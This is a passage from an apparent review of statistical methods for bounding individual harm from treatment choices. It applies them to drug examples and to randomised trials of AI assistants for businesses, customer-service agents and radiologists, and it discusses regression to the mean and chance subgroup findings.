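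The borrowed evidence can mislead if a user is assigned to the wrong subgroup. Types P and Q differ by only 20 percentage points in their success with direct answers, so after ten direct answers the best guess about a user's type would still be wrong about 26% of the time. The method might then use evidence from people who respond to the tool in the opposite way. If users form a continuum, even correctly chosen neighbours respond somewhat differently. A smooth shared function may keep this error small, but the theoretical guarantee assumes that members of a subgroup respond identically.

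New users are a further problem because they have no history. Kausik and colleagues suggest running each type's logging policy for a while, classifying the user from the responses and then switching to the best policy for that type. This works only if the interaction is long enough to identify the type and then benefit from knowing it. In the two-step example, the first answer reveals the type but also determines whether the user will subscribe, so it is then too late to switch policies.

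## Harm to individuals behind a correct average

Suppose the company runs a large, well-designed experiment on the users in the two-type example and correctly finds that the tool and direct answers both succeed 60% of the time on average. It still doesn't know how many users would be worse off if it replaced direct answers with the tool, and it couldn't find out by running a larger experiment.

### Bounds on the number of people harmed

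The fraction negatively affected (FNA) is the share of people whose own outcome would be worse under the new policy than under the old one. For a switch from direct answers to the tool, with outcomes of 0 or 1, it is:

FNA = P(Y(direct) = 1 and Y(tool) = 0)

If h is the number of users harmed out of every 100, then the experiment's results require the following pattern:

| | Would succeed with tool | Would fail with tool | Total |
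|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with direct answer | 60 − h | h | 60 |
| Would fail with direct answer | h | 40 − h | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The experiment gives only the totals, because no user received both actions. Any h from 0 to 40 fits them.

Recorded traits can narrow the range. Let m₀(x) be the success rate with direct answers among users with traits x, and m₁(x) their success rate with the tool. Kallus proves that the tightest possible bounds are:

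E[max(0, m₀(X) − m₁(X))] ≤ FNA ≤ E[min(m₀(X), 1 − m₁(X))]

The lower bound holds because a group's success rate can't fall by 30 points unless at least 30% of its members go from success to failure. The upper bound holds because every harmed user succeeds with a direct answer and fails with the tool, so the share harmed can't exceed either the success rate with a direct answer or the failure rate with the tool.

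| | Success with direct answer | Success with tool | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Type Q | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All users, types recorded | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| All users, types hidden | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the company recorded types, it would know that the tool harms at least 15% of users. The upper bound would stay at 40%, because the upper bound for each type is the tool's failure rate for that type, and those rates average 40% across users.

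Even when types are recorded, the data may only narrow the FNA to a range, because users of the same type can differ. Kallus proves that the FNA can be narrowed to a single value only if, for essentially every combination of recorded traits, the two policies choose the same action or at least one action has a guaranteed outcome. For example, if direct answers always failed for type P, switching those users to another action could not turn a success into a failure. In Kallus's simulation, the range shrank from 0 to 0.5 down to a single value, 0.25, as the recorded traits became better at predicting outcomes.

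Switching from direct answers for everyone to the better action for each type could still harm up to 10% of all users, because as many as a fifth of type P users might succeed only with a direct answer. Type Q users would keep getting direct answers, so the switch couldn't harm them.

A company has to estimate which groups lose from a change, and its model may pick the wrong users. The lower bound on harm still holds in that case. If a group chosen by its recorded traits has a lower success rate with the tool, the tool must harm at least as many people as the net drop in that group's successes, even if another group loses more. The company only has to measure the drop on users whose data it didn't use to choose the group.

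### The average effect on the worst-affected people

The fraction negatively affected (FNA) measures how many people are harmed, but not how much each of them loses, which matters for outcomes such as income or time saved. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2023) studies the average effect on the worst-affected share of the population, such as the 10% with the lowest individual effects. This measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk.

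Experiments don't identify the average effect on the worst-affected 10% of people either. Suppose outcomes under both policies follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If each person's outcome is the same under either policy, this average effect is zero. If the new policy reverses everyone's position, so that a person who scored 2 now scores −2, the average effect is about −3.5. An experiment would produce the same data in both cases. Comparing the lowest 10% of outcomes under each policy doesn't help, because those outcomes may belong to different people.

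An analyst can instead rank people by their CATE, the average effect among people with the same recorded traits, and average the CATEs of the lowest-ranked share. Kallus proves that the true average effect on the worst-affected share of the same size is at least as bad as this estimate. A negative result is therefore evidence of harm, but a result of zero may only mean that the company recorded the wrong traits.

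When outcomes are 0 or 1, the average effect on the worst-affected share α depends only on the ATE and the FNA:

max{ −1, −FNA/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α }

If the company doesn't record users' types, it can conclude only that the average effect on the worst-affected half of the assistant's users lies between −0.8 and 0. If it does record them, the range narrows to between −0.8 and −0.3, where −0.3 is the average effect on type Q users. The company could then also conclude that the average effect on the worst-affected fifth is −0.75 or worse, because at least 15% of all users go from success to failure.

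### A case study of job counselling

Kallus applied both measures to a French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand in which unemployed people were randomly offered standard services, intensive counselling from a public agency or similar counselling from private firms. Kallus considered a hypothetical switch from the private programme to the public one and counted a person as a success if they found work within six months.

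The switch would raise the re-employment rate by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But when Kallus ranked people by recorded traits such as age, education and work history, the average effect was negative among the worst-affected 56%, at 90% confidence. A policymaker looking only at the overall average might consider the switch harmless, especially if it also saved money.

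The FNA is at most about 25%, because only people who found work under the private programme had a job to lose. The 1.22-point gain was a 4.9% increase, so about 25% of people found work under that programme. The switch therefore wouldn't harm everyone in the 56% of job seekers, a group that includes people whom it wouldn't affect and may include some whom it would help.

In the earlier paper on the FNA, Kallus found that the lower bound for this switch was zero when calculated without recorded traits but positive when calculated with them, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch therefore seems likely to leave some people without a job they would otherwise have had, but the data don't identify them.

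The result depended on how much the researchers knew about each person. With only four traits (age, leaving high school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), Kallus found no significant risk. A simpler method, which averaged the lowest predicted effects, greatly exaggerated the harm because it selected people whose predictions happened to be too low.

### The greedy casino

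People's own choices can provide information that their recorded traits don't. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with an invented casino that has two slot machines. Which machine a gambler prefers depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The casino knows this and sets the chances of winning to exploit it:

| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
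|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | steady | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | steady | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play their preferred machine win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. To check this, inspectors pay randomly chosen gamblers to play randomly chosen machines. Both machines pay out exactly 30% of the time in this test, so the casino passes.

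Neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine. In the researchers' simulation, standard learning algorithms, which try both machines and favour the one that pays more, did no better than choosing at random. But a gambler who always played the machine they were not inclined to choose would win 45% of the time.

An analyst can work this out without seeing the table. Half the gamblers prefer machine 1, and they win on it 15% of the time. If the other half would win on it at a rate x, then the inspectors' result requires:

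0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5x = 0.30, so x = 0.45

The same calculation works for machine 2.

The confounding that biases estimates from a log is useful here, because people's choices depend on their hidden type and the analyst also has randomised data. If a gambler prefers machine 1, the analyst still can't tell whether the gambler is drunk but can narrow the four situations to two, and machine 2 pays more in both.

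The subtraction works for two options. When there are more, Bareinboim and colleagues suggest asking people, just before they act, what they intend to do, then randomising separately within each group of people who share an intention.

#### The search button as a signal

Unlike the gamblers, the assistant's users benefit from following their own choice. They succeed 69% of the time with the search button, but would succeed only 51% of the time if the assistant always did the opposite of what they asked.

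By combining that log with its experiment, the company can calculate how each group of users would have done with the other action:

| Users | Success with tool | Success with direct answer | Share the tool would harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0 to 0.28 |
| Didn't press it | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 to 0.40 |

The experiment alone was consistent with the tool harming no one, and the log alone made the tool look beneficial. Together they show that always using the tool would harm at least 9% of users. Recording the types would raise this lower bound to 15%, because the button is an imperfect signal of type.

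### A drug trial combined with free choice

Mueller and Pearl (2022) apply this idea to medicine in *Personalized Decision Making*. They start with a drug trial in which the death rate is 10% in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug might have no effect, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If everyone survives when patients choose for themselves whether to take it, the drug must have an effect, because otherwise 10% would still die.

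Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease, again with invented numbers. In a randomised trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. A survey finds that, outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who avoid it. Among women, it is 27% for those who take it and 70% for those who avoid it.

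The survey shows how each group fares with the option it chose, and combining it with the trial results shows how each would fare with the other option. For example, if x is the survival rate that men who avoid the drug would have if they took it, then 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3x must equal the trial's 0.49. So x = 0, meaning none of these men would survive if they took the drug.

| Group | Share of that sex | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
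|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

If every man took the drug, it would save 49% of men and kill 21%. Those killed would be the 70% of avoiders who would have survived without it. If every woman took the drug, it would save 28% of women and harm none, because all the avoiders would survive with it and none of the choosers would survive without it.

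The drug's average benefit is 28 points for both sexes, and the trial alone is consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of either sex. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has serious cause for concern.

### The dispute over individual harm

Mueller and Pearl argue that decisions should consider how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms, not only the difference between the two numbers. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". The two pairs disagree about whether individual harm is real, whether data can measure it and whether it should affect decisions.

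#### Is individual harm real?

Saying that a drug harmed a patient who died after taking it assumes that the patient would have survived without it. Mueller and Pearl treat whether the patient would have survived as a fact about that patient, even though nobody can observe it. They note that a drug that does nothing has the same average effect as one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, but the two present individuals with very different risks and opportunities.

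Dawid and Senn reply that it makes sense to speak of both outcomes as fixed in advance only if the universe is fully deterministic. Even then, doctors would lack the information to predict them. They can only work with probabilities based on what they know, and Dawid and Senn see no point in imagining what doctors could do with more information.

No data can settle this disagreement for patients. It matters less for software agents if an engineer can reset them completely, including their source of random numbers.

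#### Can data measure it?

Mueller and Pearl assume in their calculation that a treatment works the same way whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same population. They acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the first assumption, since taking part in a study can create hopes and fears that affect the result. The second may not hold because trials often recruit patients by strict health criteria. Dawid and Senn think the necessary conditions will almost never hold in practice.

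Both assumptions may be more plausible for an AI assistant that can randomise a small share of its ordinary traffic. But users who request a search may read the answer differently from users who get one without asking.

The exact figure of 21% also depends on an unusual feature of the example, which Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. Every man who avoided the drug would certainly have died with it, and every man who chose it would certainly have died without it. They show that free-choice data give an exact figure only when each choice group has at least one option with a certain outcome. Otherwise the data give a range, as with the search button. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that the data generally don't permit exact figures.

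This objection limits how precisely researchers can measure harm, but a range can still be informative. The 9% lower bound for the assistant, for example, holds even if outcomes are uncertain.

#### Does detecting harm require counterfactuals?

In a later commentary, Mueller and Pearl argued that it is vital for good decisions to consider counterfactuals, or what would have happened to the same person under the other action. They gave the drug as an example of harm that only counterfactual reasoning would detect. They also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers use to analyse real quantities.

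Sarvet and Stensrud answer that this comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl used the survey data only in the counterfactual analysis. An ordinary analysis can treat a patient's preferred treatment like any other trait and calculate the average effect separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would avoid it. The drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among the men who would avoid it, so the ordinary analysis shows both the harm and who suffers it.

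They prove that, given the same data, the lower bound on the share harmed is above zero exactly when the average effect is negative in at least one choice group. This follows from Kallus's formula, in which a group adds to the lower bound only if its success rate falls.

The theorem is about proving that harm exists, and it doesn't make the two analyses equivalent when the lower bound is zero. If the company in the two-type example had only its experiment, neither analysis would detect harm, yet the tool might still harm up to 40% of users. Estimating how many users the tool could harm requires the upper bound. That bound applies to a counterfactual quantity, even though the company can calculate it from ordinary success rates.

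#### Should it change the decision?

Dawid and Senn's main argument is the mathematical result that, among all rules that use the same information about patients, treating a patient whenever the CATE is positive produces the most recoveries. If a doctor knows only that patients are male, 49 out of 100 survive if all of them get the drug, and 21 survive if none do. Withholding the drug would prevent 21 deaths from the drug but cause 49 deaths from the disease, and Dawid and Senn "find it hard to construe this as ethical".

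They would give a similar answer to a man who worries about the 21%. His chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, however many men the drug saves or kills. If he cares only about surviving, he should take the drug.

The best argument for Mueller and Pearl's position is that the harm figure can reveal a better policy. If doctors could identify the men the drug would kill and withhold it from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%. The trial's average does not show that such a large improvement is possible. Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a genetic marker or another trait that distinguishes these men from the rest.

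Sarvet and Stensrud's analysis implies that doctors already have such a trait, because the men's choices separate the groups perfectly. Applying the standard rule to each choice group gives the drug only to the men who want it, and 70% of men survive. The rule also recommends the drug to all women, including those who would avoid it, which raises their survival from 40% under free choice to 49%. The two sides can agree here, because looking for harm and looking for groups with negative average effects lead to the same policy.

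They still disagree about cases where nobody can tell the two groups apart. A person might reasonably think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. Kallus makes a related argument about fairness, that choosing the policy with the best distribution of outcomes treats the decision as a choice between lotteries for the policymaker, when the policymaker should be concerned with the individuals who gain or lose.

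Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, express this preference as a rule, building on earlier work:

treat if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm), which is the same as P(harm) < ATE / λ

λ (lambda) measures aversion to harm. If λ = 0, harms and benefits count equally, and the rule is the same as Dawid and Senn's. If λ = 2, one harm counts as much as three benefits. For men in the drug example, the rule favours treatment if λ is below 0.28 / 0.21 = 1.33. A doctor with λ = 2 who did not know the men's preferences would withhold the drug from all of them, which would lower their survival rate by 28 percentage points.

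That loss is a mathematical fact, but whether it is worth accepting is a value judgement, and no experiment can determine λ. Dawid and Senn's theorem shows which rule maximises recoveries. It doesn't show that λ should be zero, because someone with a positive λ has a different goal.

The rule also requires deciding which system is the default, which critics have questioned. In the two-type example, if types are recorded, switching between direct answers and the tool would harm between 15% and 40% of users in either direction. Any company with a positive λ would therefore keep whichever it had launched first. This may be reasonable if users have come to rely on the existing system, but it is hard to justify if nobody has used either system yet.

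### When individual responses are random

So far, each user has had a fixed outcome for each action. But a language model that samples its words at random can answer the same question well on one attempt and badly on the next. Watson and Beckers study models in which outcomes are still partly random even after every hidden trait is known.

In their framework, a person who succeeds with probability c under the old policy and b under the new one is harmed with probability c × (1 − b). In the two-type example, if users of the same type differed only by chance, the tool would harm 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of type P users and 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of type Q users. The FNA would be exactly 26%.

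When outcomes are partly random, a user can count as harmed even if the treatment improved their chances. The tool raises every type P user's chance of success from 50% to 80%, yet 10% of them count as harmed because, by chance, they fail with the tool but would have succeeded with a direct answer. Even replacing a system with an exact copy of itself would count as harming 25% of users if each had a 50% chance of success. Few people would consider this a reason to reject the copy, so randomness strengthens Dawid and Senn's case against relying on the raw count. Watson and Beckers suggest setting λ with this in mind, for example by comparing a treatment's harm with that of a treatment that doesn't change anyone's chances.

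Allowing random responses doesn't by itself change the bounds. Watson and Beckers prove that models with and without random responses can produce exactly the same combinations of choices and outcomes. But the older assumption, monotonicity, requires that the treatment never turns a success into a failure, and random responses make it possible to state a weaker one. This assumption, stochastic monotonicity, requires only that the treatment doesn't lower anyone's chance of success.

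Another invented survey illustrates the difference. The trial results are the same as before, 49% survival with the drug and 21% without it, and 70% of patients again choose the drug. But now 40% of those who choose it survive, compared with 47% of those who avoid it.

| Data and assumption | Possible harm | Highest λ that still justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 21% | 1.33 |
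| Trial and survey | 0 to 16% | 1.75 |
| Trial and survey, nobody's chances fall | 0 to 11.5% | 2.44 |
| Trial and survey, no success becomes a failure | 0 | no limit |

With λ = 2, treatment is justified only if the harm is below 14%. The trial and survey can't establish this without the added assumption that nobody's chances fall. Watson and Beckers use this example to answer the complaint that harm is rarely identified. They argue that the doctor needs only a low enough upper bound on the harm rather than an exact figure. They add that in one of Dawid and Senn's examples of unidentified harm, the bounds justify treatment at λ = 2 without any extra assumption.

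The 11.5% is entirely bad luck, because the assumption rules out any other kind of harm. In the worst case the assumption allows, the drug is certain to save some patients and doesn't change anyone else's chances.

The assumption is therefore least useful when hidden types respond in opposite ways, since it rules that out. Data can sometimes refute it. If the treatment never lowers anyone's chances, people who choose freely can't do better on average than they would if everyone received it. So the assumption is false for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, where 70% survive under free choice and 49% when all of them take the drug. It is also false for the assistant's users, who succeed 69% of the time with the search button and 60% when the tool is always on. Even when data don't refute the assumption, it may be false, because a treatment can lower some people's chances without their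 knowing enough to avoid it.

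## Differing effects measured in trials and logs of AI systems

Ozolcer and Bae studied seven students who used a language-model health coach. They surveyed the students to measure two traits that an ordinary log would lack: health literacy (the ability to find and use health information) and self-efficacy (confidence in dealing with difficulties). The students also rated 280 of the coach's 350 responses from one to five stars.

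The researchers compared four policies on three scores. The objective score adds the result of any tool call (+1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 if there was no call) to a small engagement signal, which includes a penalty for slow answers. The satisfaction score is an estimate of the star ratings, in standard deviations. The total score combines tool results, engagement and satisfaction, with weights that depend on the student's literacy.

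| Policy | Objective | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

"Always use a tool" had the highest total. But compared with never using one, it appeared to hurt students with low literacy and high self-efficacy on both measures:

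| Literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

The winning policy scored below "never use a tool" on both unweighted measures, so its lead depends on the weights, which the researchers fixed in advance. Tool results are weighted 0.5 for high-literacy students and 0.2 for the others, while engagement is always weighted 0.2. A policy that never calls a tool has no tool results, so its whole objective score of 0.328 comes from engagement and adds little to the total.

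The group results are even less certain. With seven students in four groups, at least one group had only one member, and the paper gives no intervals for the differences between groups. The intervals for the totals come from resampling the 23 sessions rather than the seven students, so they are probably too narrow. The propensities are also estimates, and the fitted tool probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. If a true propensity of 0.30 were estimated as 0.14, for example, that record's weight would more than double.

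The two tables don't fit together either. Always using a tool raised the objective score in three of the four groups but lowered it by 0.10 overall. If the overall change were a weighted average of the group changes, the fourth group would have to make up more than half the data. Overall satisfaction would then fall by at least 0.97, but the first table shows a fall of 0.03. One possible cause is that the self-normalised estimator used for the objective score divides by a different sum of weights for each policy, so the scores of two policies can reflect different mixes of students.

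Without the surveys, the developers would have seen a slight drop on both unweighted measures and could not have calculated the total. They would have had little warning from the ratings, because differences between students explained only 1.6% of the variation. The study is a useful example of reporting results by group, but it is too small to show how much effects differ.

### An AI business mentor in Kenya

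Randomised trials give better evidence. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Of these, 322 were randomly assigned a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profits three times before the trial began and four times afterwards.

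On average, the assistant improved business performance by 0.05 standard deviations (interval −0.06 to 0.16). Among owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial, it lowered performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 8%. Among the other owners, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, although the interval just included zero. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%.

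The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among owners of weaker businesses, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the assistant raised this share by 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising cost money and may not bring in enough customers to recover it. Owners of stronger businesses more often chose advice that suited their situation. For example, one began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

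If the log had left out earlier business performance, the assistant would have appeared to make almost no difference. Analysts could not have recovered the missing trait from the full text of the conversations either. When the researchers trained a model to tell stronger from weaker businesses by the owners' messages, it was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. Gender and previous use of ChatGPT, which were also recorded, did not predict who gained.

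### Luck and regression to the mean

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, found uneven effects in every domain it covered. For example, AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, saved the most time for doctors who had been inefficient at documentation. Regression to the mean could contribute to this pattern. Some doctors who look slow in one month were merely unlucky, perhaps because they saw complicated patients, and they would tend to speed up the next month without any AI. This can make a useless tool seem to help the worst performers and hurt the best.

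A randomised trial avoids the problem of regression to the mean if analysts compare treated people with control people who had similar earlier results, because luck fades equally in both groups. Otis and colleagues made this comparison. Regression to the mean would also have pushed their results the other way, since it makes weak businesses appear to improve.

It is a more serious concern in a trial at the online retailer Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service agents, all with less than a year's experience. The company randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each customer's problem. Over four weeks, access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale. A log without the agents' earlier ratings would have shown only this small gain, but the estimates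 vary widely between agents:

| Agents, by rating before the trial | Share of chats in which they used AI | Change in rating among agents with access | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two columns are suspiciously similar. If some agents were in the lowest fifth because of bad luck, similar agents without AI should also have recovered, and subtracting their recovery should have made the estimated effect clearly smaller than the raw change. Ni and colleagues describe a model that adjusts for changes affecting all agents on a given day, but they don't mention a separate trend for each fifth, so the estimated effect may include some regression to the mean.

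We can roughly estimate the effect of regression to the mean. The agents had about 37 rated chats each before the trial, so noise would account for about a fifth of the variation between their average ratings. Regression to the mean would then raise the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by about 0.2 points and lower those of the highest-rated fifth by slightly less. After correcting for this, the lowest fifth would still gain about 0.6 points, but the highest fifth would lose only about 0.1. The correction would be larger for agents with fewer ratings.

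Other evidence suggests that the best agents did perform worse with the AI. Their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. When these agents used the AI, they also spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues report that the results hold when they group agents by other measures, such as speed. It is therefore plausible that the AI made the best agents perform worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

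Ni and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant helped technical-support agents resolve more problems per hour. Agents with less skill and experience gained the most, so these traits did predict who benefited. A log that recorded neither trait would have shown the average improvement but not how much it varied between agents.

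### Radiologists and split samples

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show that regression to the mean can easily create a false pattern. In their study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and a reference based on expert opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

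When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, less skilled radiologists seemed to gain much more from AI. Each extra point of error without AI was associated with about 0.36 points more improvement, a highly significant result. But a radiologist who happens to misjudge a case without AI will probably do better on the same case the second time. The researchers therefore used split sampling, measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, and the relationship was no longer significant.

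The benefits still seem to differ between radiologists. The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from raising error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4, while their error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14. Some of this spread is noise, so Yu and colleagues moved each estimate towards the average, and moved noisier ones further. After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists with the larger benefits improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Dividing people by their own measured effects guarantees some gap, so the tiny p-value for this difference is weak evidence that the benefits really differ. The adjustment provides better evidence, because it would have removed most of the gap if the differences had been mainly noise.

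A log that didn't identify the radiologists would have shown an average benefit close to zero. Adding their years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to the log wouldn't have helped, because these traits did not predict who gained, either separately or together.

The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points, though this happened in only 371 assessments. A hospital can't use the AI's error to decide when to show a prediction, because it doesn't yet know the correct answer.

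### Checks against chance findings

Noise can also produce false differences between subgroups when researchers test many traits. Suppose a company tests 20 unrelated traits, none of which changes the effect of its tool. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company reports only that trait, readers can't tell that it tested 19 others.

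One remedy is to name the groups before seeing the results and correct for the number of tests. Otis and colleagues registered their plan in August 2023, before surveying businesses about the assistant's effects. Of the three traits they chose, only earlier performance predicted who gained, with a p-value of 0.01, or 0.03 after correction. The corrected p-values for gender and ChatGPT use were 0.36 and 0.52. Using a separate machine-learning analysis that could combine many traits, they also rejected the hypothesis that the assistant affected everyone equally.

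The gain among stronger businesses, with a corrected p-value of 0.09, is less clear than the loss among weaker ones. The results were also weaker when the researchers applied a log-like transformation to revenue and profits, a step they consider unsuitable for their index.

A permutation test checks how large a gap between groups chance could produce. In the two-type example, the tool has an average effect of zero, so if it affected everyone equally, it would change nobody's outcome. An analyst who had recorded users' types could therefore:

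1. keep each user's type and outcome, but randomly shuffle the record of who received the tool;
2. calculate the tool's apparent effect on each type, and the gap between the two;
3. repeat this thousands of times and count how often the gap is at least as large as in the real data.

If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation. An analyst who searched 20 traits for the largest gap has to repeat the whole search in every shuffle, or the test will understate how often chance produces a large gap. The test assumes the original assignment was random, so it can't remove confounding from an ordinary log.

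#### Does the pattern replicate?

A convincing result from one trial may not apply elsewhere. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) tested two findings from an earlier experiment in which online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. In that experiment, less accurate participants gained more from AI. Among participants of similar ability, those who were well calibrated, meaning their average confidence was close to their actual accuracy, also gained more.

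Martin found the same pattern among 227 radiologists in the dataset Yu and colleagues used. AI raised their average accuracy by 0.52 percentage points. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. For each unassisted result, Martin measured both traits on other cases, which reduces the risk of regression to the mean.

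This is a partial replication. Accuracy alone narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold, and neither trait was significant in a smaller sample of 140 radiologists. The result may still explain why Yu and colleagues found no reliable predictor. A log might need to record both how often people are right and how well they judge their own answers.

Education predicted gains more clearly in a trial by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). They asked 1,174 adults to solve a business problem and gave some of them an AI assistant. The table shows how many identified the root cause:

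| Education | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 49.5% | 84.1% | 34.6 points |
| Higher | 64.7% | 88.1% | 23.4 points |

Regression to the mean is not a concern here, because education isn't a noisy measure of performance on an earlier task. The difference was significant at the 5% level, and the differences in writing and content quality were significant at 1%. If the groups were equal in size, a log that didn't record education would have shown a gain of about 29 points. That figure would have correctly indicated that each group gained, but misstated how much.

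The difference also depends on how one measures the gain. The share of people who missed the root cause fell by about two thirds in both groups, from 50.5% to 15.9% in the less educated group and from 35.3% to 11.9% in the other. The less educated group gained more percentage points mainly because more of its members would have failed without help.

In other trials, AI most helped people in the middle or at the top rather than the weakest. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave undergraduates access to AI while they learned a new topic. Test scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations, mostly because of students in the middle of the range. In the Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues, the strongest businesses benefited most. They suggest that weaker performers do well when the task is narrow and most of the AI's suggestions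 are useful, but lose out when they have to choose among good and bad advice. A company therefore can't assume that a pattern seen in customer support will hold for business advice.

### When people choose whether to use AI

Most logs record people who chose whether to use AI, and that choice can hide an effect or create a false one. The Alibaba agents were free to ignore the assistant's suggestions, and those with the lowest ratings used them about twice as often as those with the highest. If the AI had no effect and each fifth of the agents handled the same number of chats, their earlier ratings would give an average of about 3.01 for chats with AI and 3.26 for chats without it. An analyst who didn't know those earlier ratings might conclude that AI makes service worse by a quarter of a point, while the randomised comparison showed a small improvement.

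Self-selection can also make a useless tool look helpful. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) analysed the records of game players who could ask an AI for feedback. In a simple analysis, feedback appeared to improve later performance when it was on lost games and harm it when it was on won games. Both effects disappeared once the researchers modelled who asked for feedback. They concluded that motivated players would have improved anyway. This correction depends on how well the model captures motivation, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

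Randomisation within a trial does not correct for differences between people who join and people who refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing their work with and without it. In February 2026 it reported that more developers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. METR believes the missing developers probably make its estimate of the speed-up too low. This would happen if the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

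## Simulated users whose hidden traits shift

Many developers test AI assistants on simulated users instead of recruiting real people. A language model receives a short description of a person, called a persona prompt, which might specify only that the user is a 30-year-old man. The model then plays that person in a conversation with the assistant and may rate the assistant afterwards.

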